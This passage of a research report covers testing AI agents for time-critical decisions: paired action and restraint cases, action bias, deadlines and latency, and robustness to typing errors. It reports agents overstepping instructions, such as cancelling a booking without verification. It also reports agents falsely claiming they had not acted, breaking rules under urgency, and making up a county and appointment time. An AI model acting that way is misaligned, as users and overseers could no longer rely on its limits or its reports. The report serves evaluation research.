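More often, the agent received the warning and went ahead anyway. In the three situations where the problem comes to light during the task, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the failed runs. It never uncovered the problem in 23%, and it acted before it could have seen the problem in only 3%. GPT-5.5, for example, was told not to cancel a booking unless it could verify the traveller. It tried to verify the traveller five times, got an error each time and cancelled the booking anyway. Ordinary software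 could have prevented this, without any improvement in the model, by blocking the cancellation until the verification succeeded.

In 17.8% of the restraint runs, the agent took no action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. If an agent in a time-critical system stopped silently, nobody would handle the case until the deadline passed and the fallback action began. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't, which could stop a person from repairing the damage in time.

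### Poor judgement and a tendency to act

A model can fail a paired test because it cannot tell the two cases apart, or because it can but leans too far towards acting. Liu and colleagues separate these with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of restraint cases in which the model holds back, and F the share of action cases in which it wrongly holds back. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

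c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the cases apart. A positive c means it leans towards acting.

Suppose one model holds back in 84% of restraint cases and 16% of action cases, which gives it a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Another holds back in 50% of restraint cases and 2.3% of action cases, so its d′ is also 2 but its c is 1. The two models distinguish restraint cases from action cases equally well, but the second requires a stronger reason to hold back.

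All 17 models had a positive c, and for 15 of them it was clearly above zero. But models with similar judgement (d′) could lean by very different amounts (c). GPT-5.5 had a d′ of 1.78 and a c of 0.47, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a d′ of 1.73 and a c of 0.01.

Changing the instructions mainly changes c, so whether it helps depends on the model's initial c. The researchers added a paragraph telling agents to check each request for problems and to refuse or ask if they found any. Gemini 3 Flash, which leaned strongly towards acting, improved its paired score from 40.1% to 62.9%. Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Its pass rate rose from 79.0% to 92.9% on the restraint cases but fell from 76.1% to 56.4% on the action cases. The researchers wrote the paragraph with the eight situations in mind, so developers who don't know which problems will come up should expect smaller gains.

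### What might cause action bias

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias comes from training. Developers train coding agents by rewarding them for correct solutions to tasks, nearly all of which require a change to the code. The agents have therefore rarely, if ever, been rewarded for changing nothing. This would explain why permission to stop helped so much more than an instruction to check.

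The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one only on tasks that need a change and the other on a mixture of tasks that do and don't, and compare them on the same pairs. The existing evidence is indirect. Between DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 Pro models, d′ hardly changed but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which is what Liu and colleagues would expect from training that rewards action. Other changes between model generations went the opposite way. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned less towards acting than Gemini 3 Flash and was also better at telling the cases apart. Different training could explain that too, but the companies have not made their training data public.

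A simpler explanation is that a bug report implies there is a bug, and an agent may accept this without question. If so, it would help to write requests that don't assume action is needed, such as "Decide whether this server needs a restart" instead of "Fix this server".

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A developer could write an action threshold into the prompt if the model could apply it by itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a certain percentage and otherwise to pass the question on. As the percentage rose, the models passed on more questions, and they were more likely to pass on questions they had been less confident about beforehand.

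But the models did not apply the threshold accurately. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer and to pass when the stated threshold equalled its confidence. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that this point came at a threshold of roughly 1.8 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percentages. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, the threshold at this point was only 46%. If told to answer whenever it was more than 50% confident, it would therefore pass on about half of the questions on which it was 80% confident.

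The other models deviated in different ways. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made the model pass on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one with the highest pass rate. These were older models answering quiz questions, with no penalty for passing. Still, the results are another reason to let ordinary software compare the model's probability with the threshold.

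### How the choice forms during reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model settles on an action. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned about which way to move through a simple grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers cut its reasoning short at many points and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. In the median decision, it settled about halfway through its reasoning, and the rest did not change its choice.

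When the model did state a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, or more than ten seconds at 50 tokens a second. If the same is true of urgent tasks, software that detects when the choice has settled could save much of the reasoning time, but a person reading the reasoning as it appears would learn of a bad choice late. However, the model had to move at every step, so the study doesn't show how a model decides to hold back. The model also sometimes settled on a bad choice. In three of the study's examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

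### Evidence of the opposite bias

Some models are biased towards inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must decide whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to intervene. A model that favours killing the deer will answer "yes" and then "no", and one that favours letting it live will answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times is avoiding action rather than consistently favouring either outcome.

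The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Seven of them answered "no" to both more often than "yes" to both. An earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, which used 13 pairs, found that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

These results probably overstate how often models avoid acting in ordinary decisions. The researchers chose dilemmas on which schools of moral philosophy disagree. On the dilemmas the researchers left out, the models answered "no" both times much less often (12% on average, against 30%). Inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that favours that word would get the same score. The models were small or old, and within each family the larger model showed less of the bias.

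Models can favor inaction in moral dilemmas and still be biased toward action as coding agents, because a coding agent has a job to do and tools to do it with, while a model in a dilemma only gives an opinion. In the medical tests described earlier, models also erred in both directions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will lean the same way in a new task, and the test has to use cases from that task.

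### What urgency does

None of these tests had a real deadline. In AgentAbstain, nothing changes while the agent works, and asking the user a question takes no time. In an emergency, asking may use up the time in which action would have helped, so a response that these tests count as correct restraint could be a failure to act in time. The models might also behave differently under time pressure. A few studies have tested this by stating in the prompt that a task is urgent, with mixed results.

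Two studies suggest that urgency can lead agents to break rules. A 2026 study of trading agents gave them deadlines and sales targets in *BazaarBench*, a simulated online marketplace. The number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. That is a small increase relative to the number of deals, from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals, and the targets may have caused it instead of the deadlines. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that urgent deadlines led agents to break rules more often than the other kinds of pressure it tested, such as appeals to cost or authority.

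A hurried user can also cause an agent to skip questions it should ask. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that help people find social services, describes a user who asked for housing help and told the agent to hurry up. The agent, GPT-4.1 mini, made up a county and an appointment time instead of asking for them or leaving them blank, and it recommended the wrong service. This single example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

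*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found no such effect when it withheld the evidence that agents needed before acting. A DeepSeek agent acted in 23 of 43 cases without urgent wording and in 18 with it. A GLM agent acted in 20 cases without it and 18 with it, and a Qwen agent acted in 23 of 42 cases either way. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Urgent wording can also be useful. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent prompts made nearly all the models tested write shorter answers. Llama-70B used 6% to 10% fewer tokens on three sets of questions, with almost no change in accuracy. At 50 tokens a second, a 10% cut would reduce the time to generate a 289-token answer from 5.8 seconds to 5.2.

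Models may also fail to act because they don't know how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes of simulated speaking time. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated the seconds remaining. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so they could negotiate but not keep track of time. In some conditions, urgent wording worked better than a countdown, but the effects differed between models.

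A test of urgency should include both urgent wording and obstacles that use up the available time. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent wording from pressure that builds during a task as the permitted ways of finishing it become slower or stop working. For example, an agent whose verification tool keeps failing as a deadline approaches is under the second kind of pressure, even if nobody has told it to hurry.

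### How to run a paired test

The test has four steps:

1. Write the pairs. Start from real cases in which the system should act, and change one fact so that it should not. Then do the reverse, starting from false alarms. Include cases where the problem has already been solved, has been only partly solved, or comes to light only after the agent has begun. Clinicians, engineers or other experts in the task should agree on the right response to each case, including whether there is time to ask a question.
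2. Score both sides. Record the paired score, but also the share of errors on each side, because two models with the same paired score can make opposite errors. Check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, and count silent stops separately.
3. Compare the errors with the chosen threshold, using the costs of a miss and of a false alarm.
4. Run all the pairs again after every change of instructions, even if the change was meant to affect only one side.

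A paired test contains as many action cases as restraint cases, but real work usually doesn't, so comparing the test's results with the threshold needs some care. Suppose a new instruction for the message-triage service reduces false alarms from 30% to 10% of the restraint cases but raises misses from 4% to 8% of the emergencies. In a test with 100 pairs, it avoids 20 false alarms and causes 4 more misses, a ratio of 5 to 1. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, these results make the instruction look like a clear mistake.

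In use, however, messages that resemble emergencies may be much more common than emergencies. If the service receives 2,000 of them a day along with its 200 emergencies, the new instruction avoids 400 false alarms and causes 8 more misses. That is 50 fewer false alarms for each extra miss, still too few to justify the instruction. It would be worth using if the service received more than 4,000 such messages a day. The service should estimate how many it receives from its own records. It should not apply the test's false-alarm rates of 30% and 10% to all 9,800 harmless messages, because most of those are much easier to recognise than the restraint cases in the test.

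For the server agent, a needless restart does 50 units of harm and a missed one does 5. Over 100 pairs, the same change in error rates would prevent 1,000 units of harm from needless restarts and add only 20 from missed ones. The agent's owner should therefore adopt the instruction, unless servers that need a restart are far more common than servers that only seem to need one.

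## Measuring whether a good answer arrives before the deadline

The paired tests in the previous section gave an answer the same score whether it took a second or a minute. Measuring speed separately gives two figures, such as 95% accurate and 95% on time, but not the share of answers that are both correct and on time. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested two versions of a reasoning model on the same 1,000 questions, and they answered 78.6% and 78.2% correctly. When only answers within 1,000 tokens counted, their scores were 28.4% and 3.7%.

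### Why the two figures cannot be multiplied

Suppose the message-triage model recognises 95% of emergencies, and 95% of all its answers arrive within five seconds. If answers about emergencies are late no more often than the others, the model catches about 90% of emergencies in time, or 180 of the 200 a day. But an emergency may well take more reasoning than a request for an appointment. If 60 of the day's 500 late answers are about emergencies, only 140 emergencies get an answer in time, and the model recognises about 133 of those.

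Barazandeh and colleagues give a general formula for this error. They define the value of an answer as its gain over the fallback action, so an answer that agrees with the fallback is worth nothing, however fast it is. Let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, v_on their average value, and v_late the average value of the late ones. The average over all answers is t × v_on + (1 − t) × v_late, and multiplying it by t gives the predicted value. But the system uses only the on-time answers, so it really gets t × v_on. The difference is:

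error = t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on)

For example, suppose half the answers arrive on time. The on-time answers gain 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35, so the average is 0.2 and the predicted gain is 0.1. The delivered gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction, because the late answers were the valuable ones. (If some answers are unusable, t is the on-time share of the usable ones, and the error shrinks in proportion to the share that is usable.)

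The error is zero if all answers are on time, all are late, or late and on-time answers are equally valuable. If late answers are worth less, multiplying gives too low a figure.

### The laboratory experiment

To test whether a model's late answers are more valuable, Barazandeh and colleagues simulated decisions about samples of optical fibre and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. The model saw noisy measurements and had to accept or reject each sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned nothing. Because the researchers had defined the simulation completely, they could calculate the probability that each sample was good, and from that the exact expected value of each answer.

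They gave 1,200 new decisions to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, once in fast mode with reasoning off and once with reasoning at low effort. The prompt allowed 60 seconds. Afterwards they checked which recorded answers would have met a deadline of 2.1 seconds after sending, and replaced the rest with the fallback, which was to reject.

| At a deadline of 2.1 seconds | Fast mode | Reasoning |
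|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average value of on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average value of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Value per decision predicted by multiplying | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Value per decision delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

In reasoning mode, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones. Multiplying made the two modes look equal, but reasoning mode delivered about half of its predicted value and less than half of what fast mode delivered. The table's predictions are averages over 12 groups of similar decisions. A single multiplication over all 1,200 decisions predicts 0.073 for reasoning mode, about three times what it delivered.

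When the fallback is to reject, only an acceptance can improve on it, and acceptances took longer. With reasoning on, the median acceptance arrived after 4.6 seconds and the median rejection after 2.0. Only 45 of the 231 acceptances met the deadline. Even with reasoning on, the model could skip it, and 96% of its on-time answers contained none. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. Harder decisions may both need more reasoning and offer more to gain, so this pattern doesn't prove that the reasoning created the value.

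The researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new decisions. Late reasoning answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 against 0.066), and multiplying again overstated reasoning's advantage. This time reasoning delivered slightly more than fast mode, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that multiplying misleads for this model, but not that fast mode is better with a 2.1-second deadline. With the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, late and on-time reasoning answers were closer in value (0.318 against 0.236).

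### When timing starts

Two further experiments, with 600 new decisions each, compared two choices of when to start timing. When timing started as the request was sent, reasoning had almost no advantage over fast mode with a 2.1-second deadline (0.005) and a clear advantage with a 60-second deadline (0.123). When timing started as the measurement became available, the advantage was zero at 2.1 seconds and 0.143 at 60 seconds.

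On the second clock, at least 96.5% of answers in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline, although 99% of the fast-mode answers arrived less than 2.1 seconds after the request was sent. The software spaced its requests at least six seconds apart and did some preparation before sending them. Together these added a median of 4.6 seconds, so a faster model would have made almost no difference. The researchers chose the spacing, but a live service has other delays, such as transcribing a call or looking up a patient's record. A test that starts timing when the request is sent leaves these out.

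### How the fallback changes the result

Barazandeh and colleagues also scored the first 1,200 decisions as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late. With the same answers and arrival times, reasoning fell short of fast mode by 0.222 at 2.1 seconds, up from 0.025, because late answers now let bad samples through. At 4 and 6 seconds, multiplying understated reasoning's advantage instead of overstating it. A result measured with one fallback may therefore not hold for another.

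In the message-triage example, the fallback is a queue that nurses sort by hand, so the harm from a late answer depends on how quickly they get to the message. Suppose again that 60 emergencies and 440 other messages get late answers, and that the model raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless messages it answers in time, which makes 936 false alarms. The model also misses 7 emergencies that it answers in time. If the nurses take hours, the 60 late emergencies count as misses too. With each miss counted as 100 false alarms, the daily penalty is 67 × 100 + 936 = 7,636. If the nurses sort every late message correctly within minutes, only the 7 misses remain and the penalty is 1,636. Either way, sorting 500 messages takes about four hours of nurses' time.

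A faster setting is always on time, catches 90% of emergencies with 6% false alarms, and costs 2,588. It is the better choice if the nurses are slow, but probably not if they are quick, so choosing between the settings requires timing the nurses as well as the model.

### Comparing models at a given deadline

The most accurate model may not deliver the most value by the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues compared four Claude models in six configurations on 480 decisions, split equally across three difficulty levels. The best possible value was 0.476 per decision. In the table, latency starts when the request is sent, and the 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of answers arrived.

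| Configuration | Median latency | 90th percentile | Value by 2.1 s | Value by 4 s | Value by 10 s | Value by 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 1.6 s | 3.7 s | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 4.7 s | 10.0 s | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
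| Opus 5.5, reasoning, faster paid service | 2.1 s | 4.3 s | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| Fable 5.1, reasoning | 3.3 s | 20.6 s | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

With a 60-second deadline, Opus was the best model. With a 2.1-second deadline, its standard service delivered the least of any configuration, and Sonnet in fast mode delivered the most. The faster Opus service, which costs twice as much per token, was the best for deadlines of 4 seconds or more, but the standard service was nearly as good from 10 seconds on.

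The stronger models slowed down most on hard decisions. Median latency rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones for standard Opus, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Fable. By 2.1 seconds, no configuration had delivered more than 0.044 out of a possible 0.422 on the hard decisions. A test made up mostly of easy cases would therefore understate both how late these models are and how much they lose by being late.

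Multiplying overstated the value of Haiku's reasoning at 2.1 seconds by 0.074, more than the 0.062 the reasoning delivered. It understated the value for Fable by 0.026 and was almost exact for both fast modes. The researchers also checked whether the error would lead a laboratory to choose the wrong configuration. The choice changed in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of the differences was clearly more than chance. Multiplying may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but not for checking whether a system stays within an acceptable rate of misses.

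### Latency percentiles

Median latency describes the typical answer but not how slow the slowest half are. In the table, Fable has a shorter median latency than standard Opus, but its 90th percentile is twice as long. With a ten-second deadline, about 10% of Opus's answers would be late, and a larger share of Fable's would be.

If the triage service's 99th percentile is exactly five seconds, 100 of its 10,000 daily answers are late. With a median of one second, it could have 100 late answers or 4,000. High percentiles matter even more for an agent that makes several requests in a row. If each of ten requests has an independent 1% chance of stalling past the deadline, nearly 10% of tasks will be late.

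A system can meet its deadline at the 95th percentile and still often be late when it needs to act. In the earlier example, 95% of all answers met the five-second deadline, but only 70% of those about emergencies did. Testers should therefore report the percentage of on-time answers separately for cases in which the system needs to act.

### Server load

Developers often measure latency by sending one request at a time, but in live use many requests may share a server. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once. The deadline was 45 seconds after the burst began.

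| | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning answers usable and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of reasoning answers | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Average arrival of fast answers | 2.6 s | 14.2 s |
| Speed of each reasoning answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Total output of the server (reasoning bursts) | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |

The server's total output tripled under the heavier load, but each answer was written at half the speed. The average reasoning answer took 48 seconds longer, with about 40 of those seconds due to slower writing and most of the rest to a longer wait for the first token. An answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds only if n is at most about r × (s − t₀), where t₀ is the time at which the first token arrives and r is the number of tokens written per second after that. For a 45-second deadline, the heavier load lowered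 this limit from roughly 1,500 tokens to 600, while the median reasoning answer under that load had about 1,260.

All the fast answers, which were only seven tokens long, met the 45-second deadline. But an average of 14.2 seconds would fail the triage service's five-second limit, and a test with 8 requests would not have revealed that failure.

Simultaneous requests strain a system more than ordinary traffic does. In a separate test, up to 56 simulated laboratories sent requests at their natural pace, the model answered without reasoning, and no lasting queue formed. But emergency calls do come in bursts, since a storm or a motorway crash can prompt many within minutes. The New Orleans system described earlier takes calls only when every operator is busy.

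Large commercial services have more capacity, but customers cannot see how busy the services are. When the researchers raised the rate of requests to Haiku from one every two seconds to five a second, median latency, measured from each request's scheduled time, did not rise. But a test that reported only the median would have missed a slowdown in one of the three one-minute periods at the higher rate, when fast mode's 90th percentile latency was 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 seconds in the other periods.

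### Choosing the reasoning effort

More reasoning effort is useful only if it improves the answers and they still arrive in time. In a study of 1,200 decisions without a deadline, Haiku's average shortfall from the best possible decision fell from 0.268 in fast mode to 0.057 with low-effort reasoning. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement, but the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds of the request fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. In fast mode, Haiku often requested more measurements or adjustments when there was no time left for them, and avoiding this mistake accounted for much of the gain from low effort. Reasoning might help less on tasks where this mistake isn't possible.

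Effort also includes the choice of model size. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes play text adventures under a time limit, with a delay added after each action. With no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion versions on one of the four games because it could take more turns. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models got about the same number of turns, and the 32-billion model consistently did best. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for slow tools therefore loses little time by using a larger model.

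A developer can also send a fast request and a slower reasoning request together instead of choosing between them. The system uses the reasoning answer if it arrives in time, otherwise the fast answer, and the fallback only if both are late or unusable. Barazandeh and colleagues tried this rule on recorded answers to 600 decisions at each of five deadlines. At 2.1 seconds, it delivered 0.052 per decision, compared with 0.035 for the better single mode. At 4 seconds, it delivered 0.117, compared with 0.098. It gained nothing at 10 and 60 seconds, where reasoning was nearly always on time. Sending both requests cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. In a live trial with 600 new decisions, the average gain was 0.0125, but the margin of error included zero.

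The rule is attractive for message triage, where a quick label is usually better than waiting in the nurses' queue. It helps only if the fast answer is better than the fallback. If fast mode tends to label emergencies "routine", some emergencies that the nurses would have caught would go to the ordinary inbox.

### Stopping reasoning early

Models often respond badly when their reasoning is cut off at the deadline. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped several open models partway through mathematics and programming problems and made them answer. Later interruptions usually led to more accurate answers. After an early stop on hard problems, however, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments. Some answers grew to ten times their normal length, so stopping the reasoning did not produce a quick answer. Wen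 and colleagues also cut off DeepSeek's R1 in their games. It usually had no move ready and scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model without long reasoning.

A better method is to check along the way whether the model already has an answer. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, added a small trained component to Qwen3.5-4B that reads off a probability for each possible answer, even from unfinished reasoning. Their system first decides whether a question needs reasoning at all. If so, it checks the probabilities at intervals and stops once they clearly favour one answer. This is how it compared with fixed amounts of reasoning on 768 multiple-choice questions about logic and science:

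| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 71.0% | 0.08 s |
| Up to 512 tokens | 77.1% | 4.8 s |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 85.5% | 9.4 s |
| Up to 2,048 tokens | 87.1% | 17.4 s |
| Stop when the answer is clear (at most 1,024 tokens) | 84.4% | 5.1 s |

Early stopping took 46% less time than using the full 1,024 tokens and reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Part of the saving came from skipping reasoning on some questions. In a separate comparison on identical reasoning, stopping early saved 34% of the time and produced two fewer correct answers. But the questions had no deadline, and an average time of 5.1 seconds doesn't show how many answers would arrive within five seconds. The hardest questions, on which the probabilities stay close together for longest, would still be the most likely to miss a deadline.

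### Reacting and planning in parallel

Wen and colleagues built their three games, called Real-Time Reasoning Gym, to test models on tasks that keep changing while the model reasons. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake food appears and disappears, and in Overcooked a partner moves about the same kitchen. Each game moves on after a fixed number of tokens. As described earlier, quick replies failed on hard versions of the games, and long planning failed when time was short.

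The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One plans continuously, and the other chooses a move near the end of each step, using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far. As the games got harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while the score for quick replies alone fell to 0.15. As the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score for planning alone fell to 0.05.

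The advantage held when the researchers used real time instead of tokens:

| Game | AgileThinker | Quick replies | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Each step in this check lasted six minutes, so it supports the design for tasks that unfold over many minutes, such as managing a long system failure, but is not evidence about five-second decisions. The quick model also needs enough time to read the plan and finish its reply. It did badly with 500 tokens per step, and the best amount ranged from about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens depending on the game.

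### Training under time pressure

Models usually learn to reason on tasks that pause while they think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. The model received new observations mid-reasoning, and the time per step shrank gradually during training, from 1,600 tokens to as few as 50.

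They compared it with a model trained on games that waited and with one trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning before each move. These are the results on a version of Frogger that none of the models had trained on, with 50 tokens per step:

| Training | Games won | Lost by a wrong move | Lost by acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
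| Moving game, rising time pressure | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model trained on waiting games made no wrong moves but was always too late. The capped model was never late but usually moved wrongly. Only the model trained on moving games kept both kinds of error fairly low. With 400 tokens per step, the capped model did slightly better than the model trained on moving games, winning 97.2% of games compared with 94.6%, so the new training was worthwhile mainly when time was very short.

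Each part of the method raised the score on the versions of Snake used in training, tested at 50 tokens per step. A model trained on games that pause while it reasons scored 0.02. Training on games that keep moving raised the score to 0.55. Adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure raised it to 0.85.

AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, averaging 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar versions of the games. It had far less time per step and used a much smaller model than in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so the two results don't contradict each other. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, in simple games, and measured time in tokens. Their method also requires control over how fast the environment moves, which developers have in a simulation but not in a hospital.

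### Whether models adjust to a stated deadline

Telling a model its deadline is much easier than training it, but the evidence so far suggests it does little. Barazandeh and colleagues compared prompts that stated the real deadline, 2.1 or 10 seconds, with prompts that allowed 60 seconds. For Haiku with reasoning and for Opus, the delivered value changed by no more than 0.02, though the margins of error allow for a change of up to about 0.05.

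Ma and colleagues gave each model 75% of the time it had previously taken on the same question, and a tool for checking how much time had passed. GPT-5.1 finished in time on 33% of problems from a mathematics competition, 48% of graduate-level science questions and 34% of a broader set of mathematics problems. It checked the time on only 8% of the questions in the last two sets. Training Qwen3-8B with time limits raised its on-time rate from 30% to 53% on the competition problems, from 36% to 52% on the science questions and from 48% to 56% on the broader mathematics set, but it was still late on almost half of the questions.

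Time reminders help only in some forms. In the negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues simulated, telling agents how many seconds remained helped, but repeating the original time limit did not reliably help. Asking the agents to estimate the remaining time themselves helped some models and harmed others.

When Wu and colleagues told models partway through hard problems to answer faster, some abandoned their reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Developers should therefore use ordinary software to enforce the deadline, and test any wording about time as they would any other prompt change.

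### How to measure

1. Start the clock when the evidence appears, such as when the patient's message arrives, and stop it when the software has an answer it can use. Also record when the request was sent and when the first token came back, to show where the time went.
2. Apply a realistic load. Replay the arrival times of the service's busiest hours, including any other requests that share the server. Faults and outages need tests of their own, which a later section covers.
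3. Record the value and arrival time of each answer together. Keep the late answers, because they show what a longer deadline would be worth. The same records can later help to set the limits for latency alarms in live use.
4. Score the action that the system carried out, which is the model's answer if it was usable and on time and the fallback if not. Include the fallback's own errors and delays, and run the fallback alone on the same cases to see whether the model adds anything.

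Four messages to the triage service show what such a record looks like. Here the deadline is five seconds from arrival, a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and the nurses are an hour behind:

| Message | Model's answer | Arrival | Action carried out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rash | Routine | 1.2 s | Ordinary inbox | 0 |
| Repeat prescription | Emergency | 2.8 s | Clinician alerted | 1 |
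| Signs of a stroke | Emergency | 4.1 s | Clinician alerted | 0 |
| Chest pain, vaguely described | Emergency | 6.3 s | Nurses' queue, read an hour later | 100 |

An accuracy test would find one error here, the false alarm about the prescription. Almost all of the harm comes from the message about chest pain, which the model labelled correctly.

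## Testing changes in users' wording and in input format

Unlike the paired tests described earlier, which change one fact in a case and check that the answer changes with it, these tests change only how the facts are presented. The answer should stay the same. For example, a patient with chest pain should get the same label whether the message is neat or full of typing errors.

Four kinds of change need separate tests:

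- A paraphrase keeps every fact and the request. "My chest has felt tight for an hour" becomes "For the past hour I've had a tightness in my chest".
- Typing errors and style change the surface of the text, as in "my chset has felt tight" or "oh wow, my chest feels really tight".
- A change of layout affects how the prompt or data is arranged, such as the order of the fields in a patient record or the character between them.
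- Irrelevant or lengthy context surrounds the message with other text, such as three years of repeat prescriptions.

Developers choose the instructions and layout and can keep them unchanged after testing, but they cannot control what users write. Much of the research tests reworded instructions, so it is more useful for choosing a prompt than for predicting how a model will handle patients' own words.

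### Paraphrases

Suppose the triage service tests 200 emergencies, each worded in five ways, and the model catches 190 of the 200 in each set of wordings. Its average is 95% whether it misses the same 10 emergencies each time or a different 10. But it catches 190 emergencies in all five wordings in the first case, and only 150 in the second.

Results from a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), resemble the second case more than the first. Sadrieh tested four models from two families on tasks that each had several differently worded instructions. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example. On two tasks, the figure was above 70%. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so a developer who picks the instruction with the highest average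 score will still get some cases wrong that another instruction would have got right.

### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one word in ten in questions from four standard tests. In each chosen word, they either replaced a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters. The tests cover reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge, continuing a passage and school arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracy over all four:

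| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable, so a developer who accepts a longer wait for it cannot expect it to compensate for typing errors.

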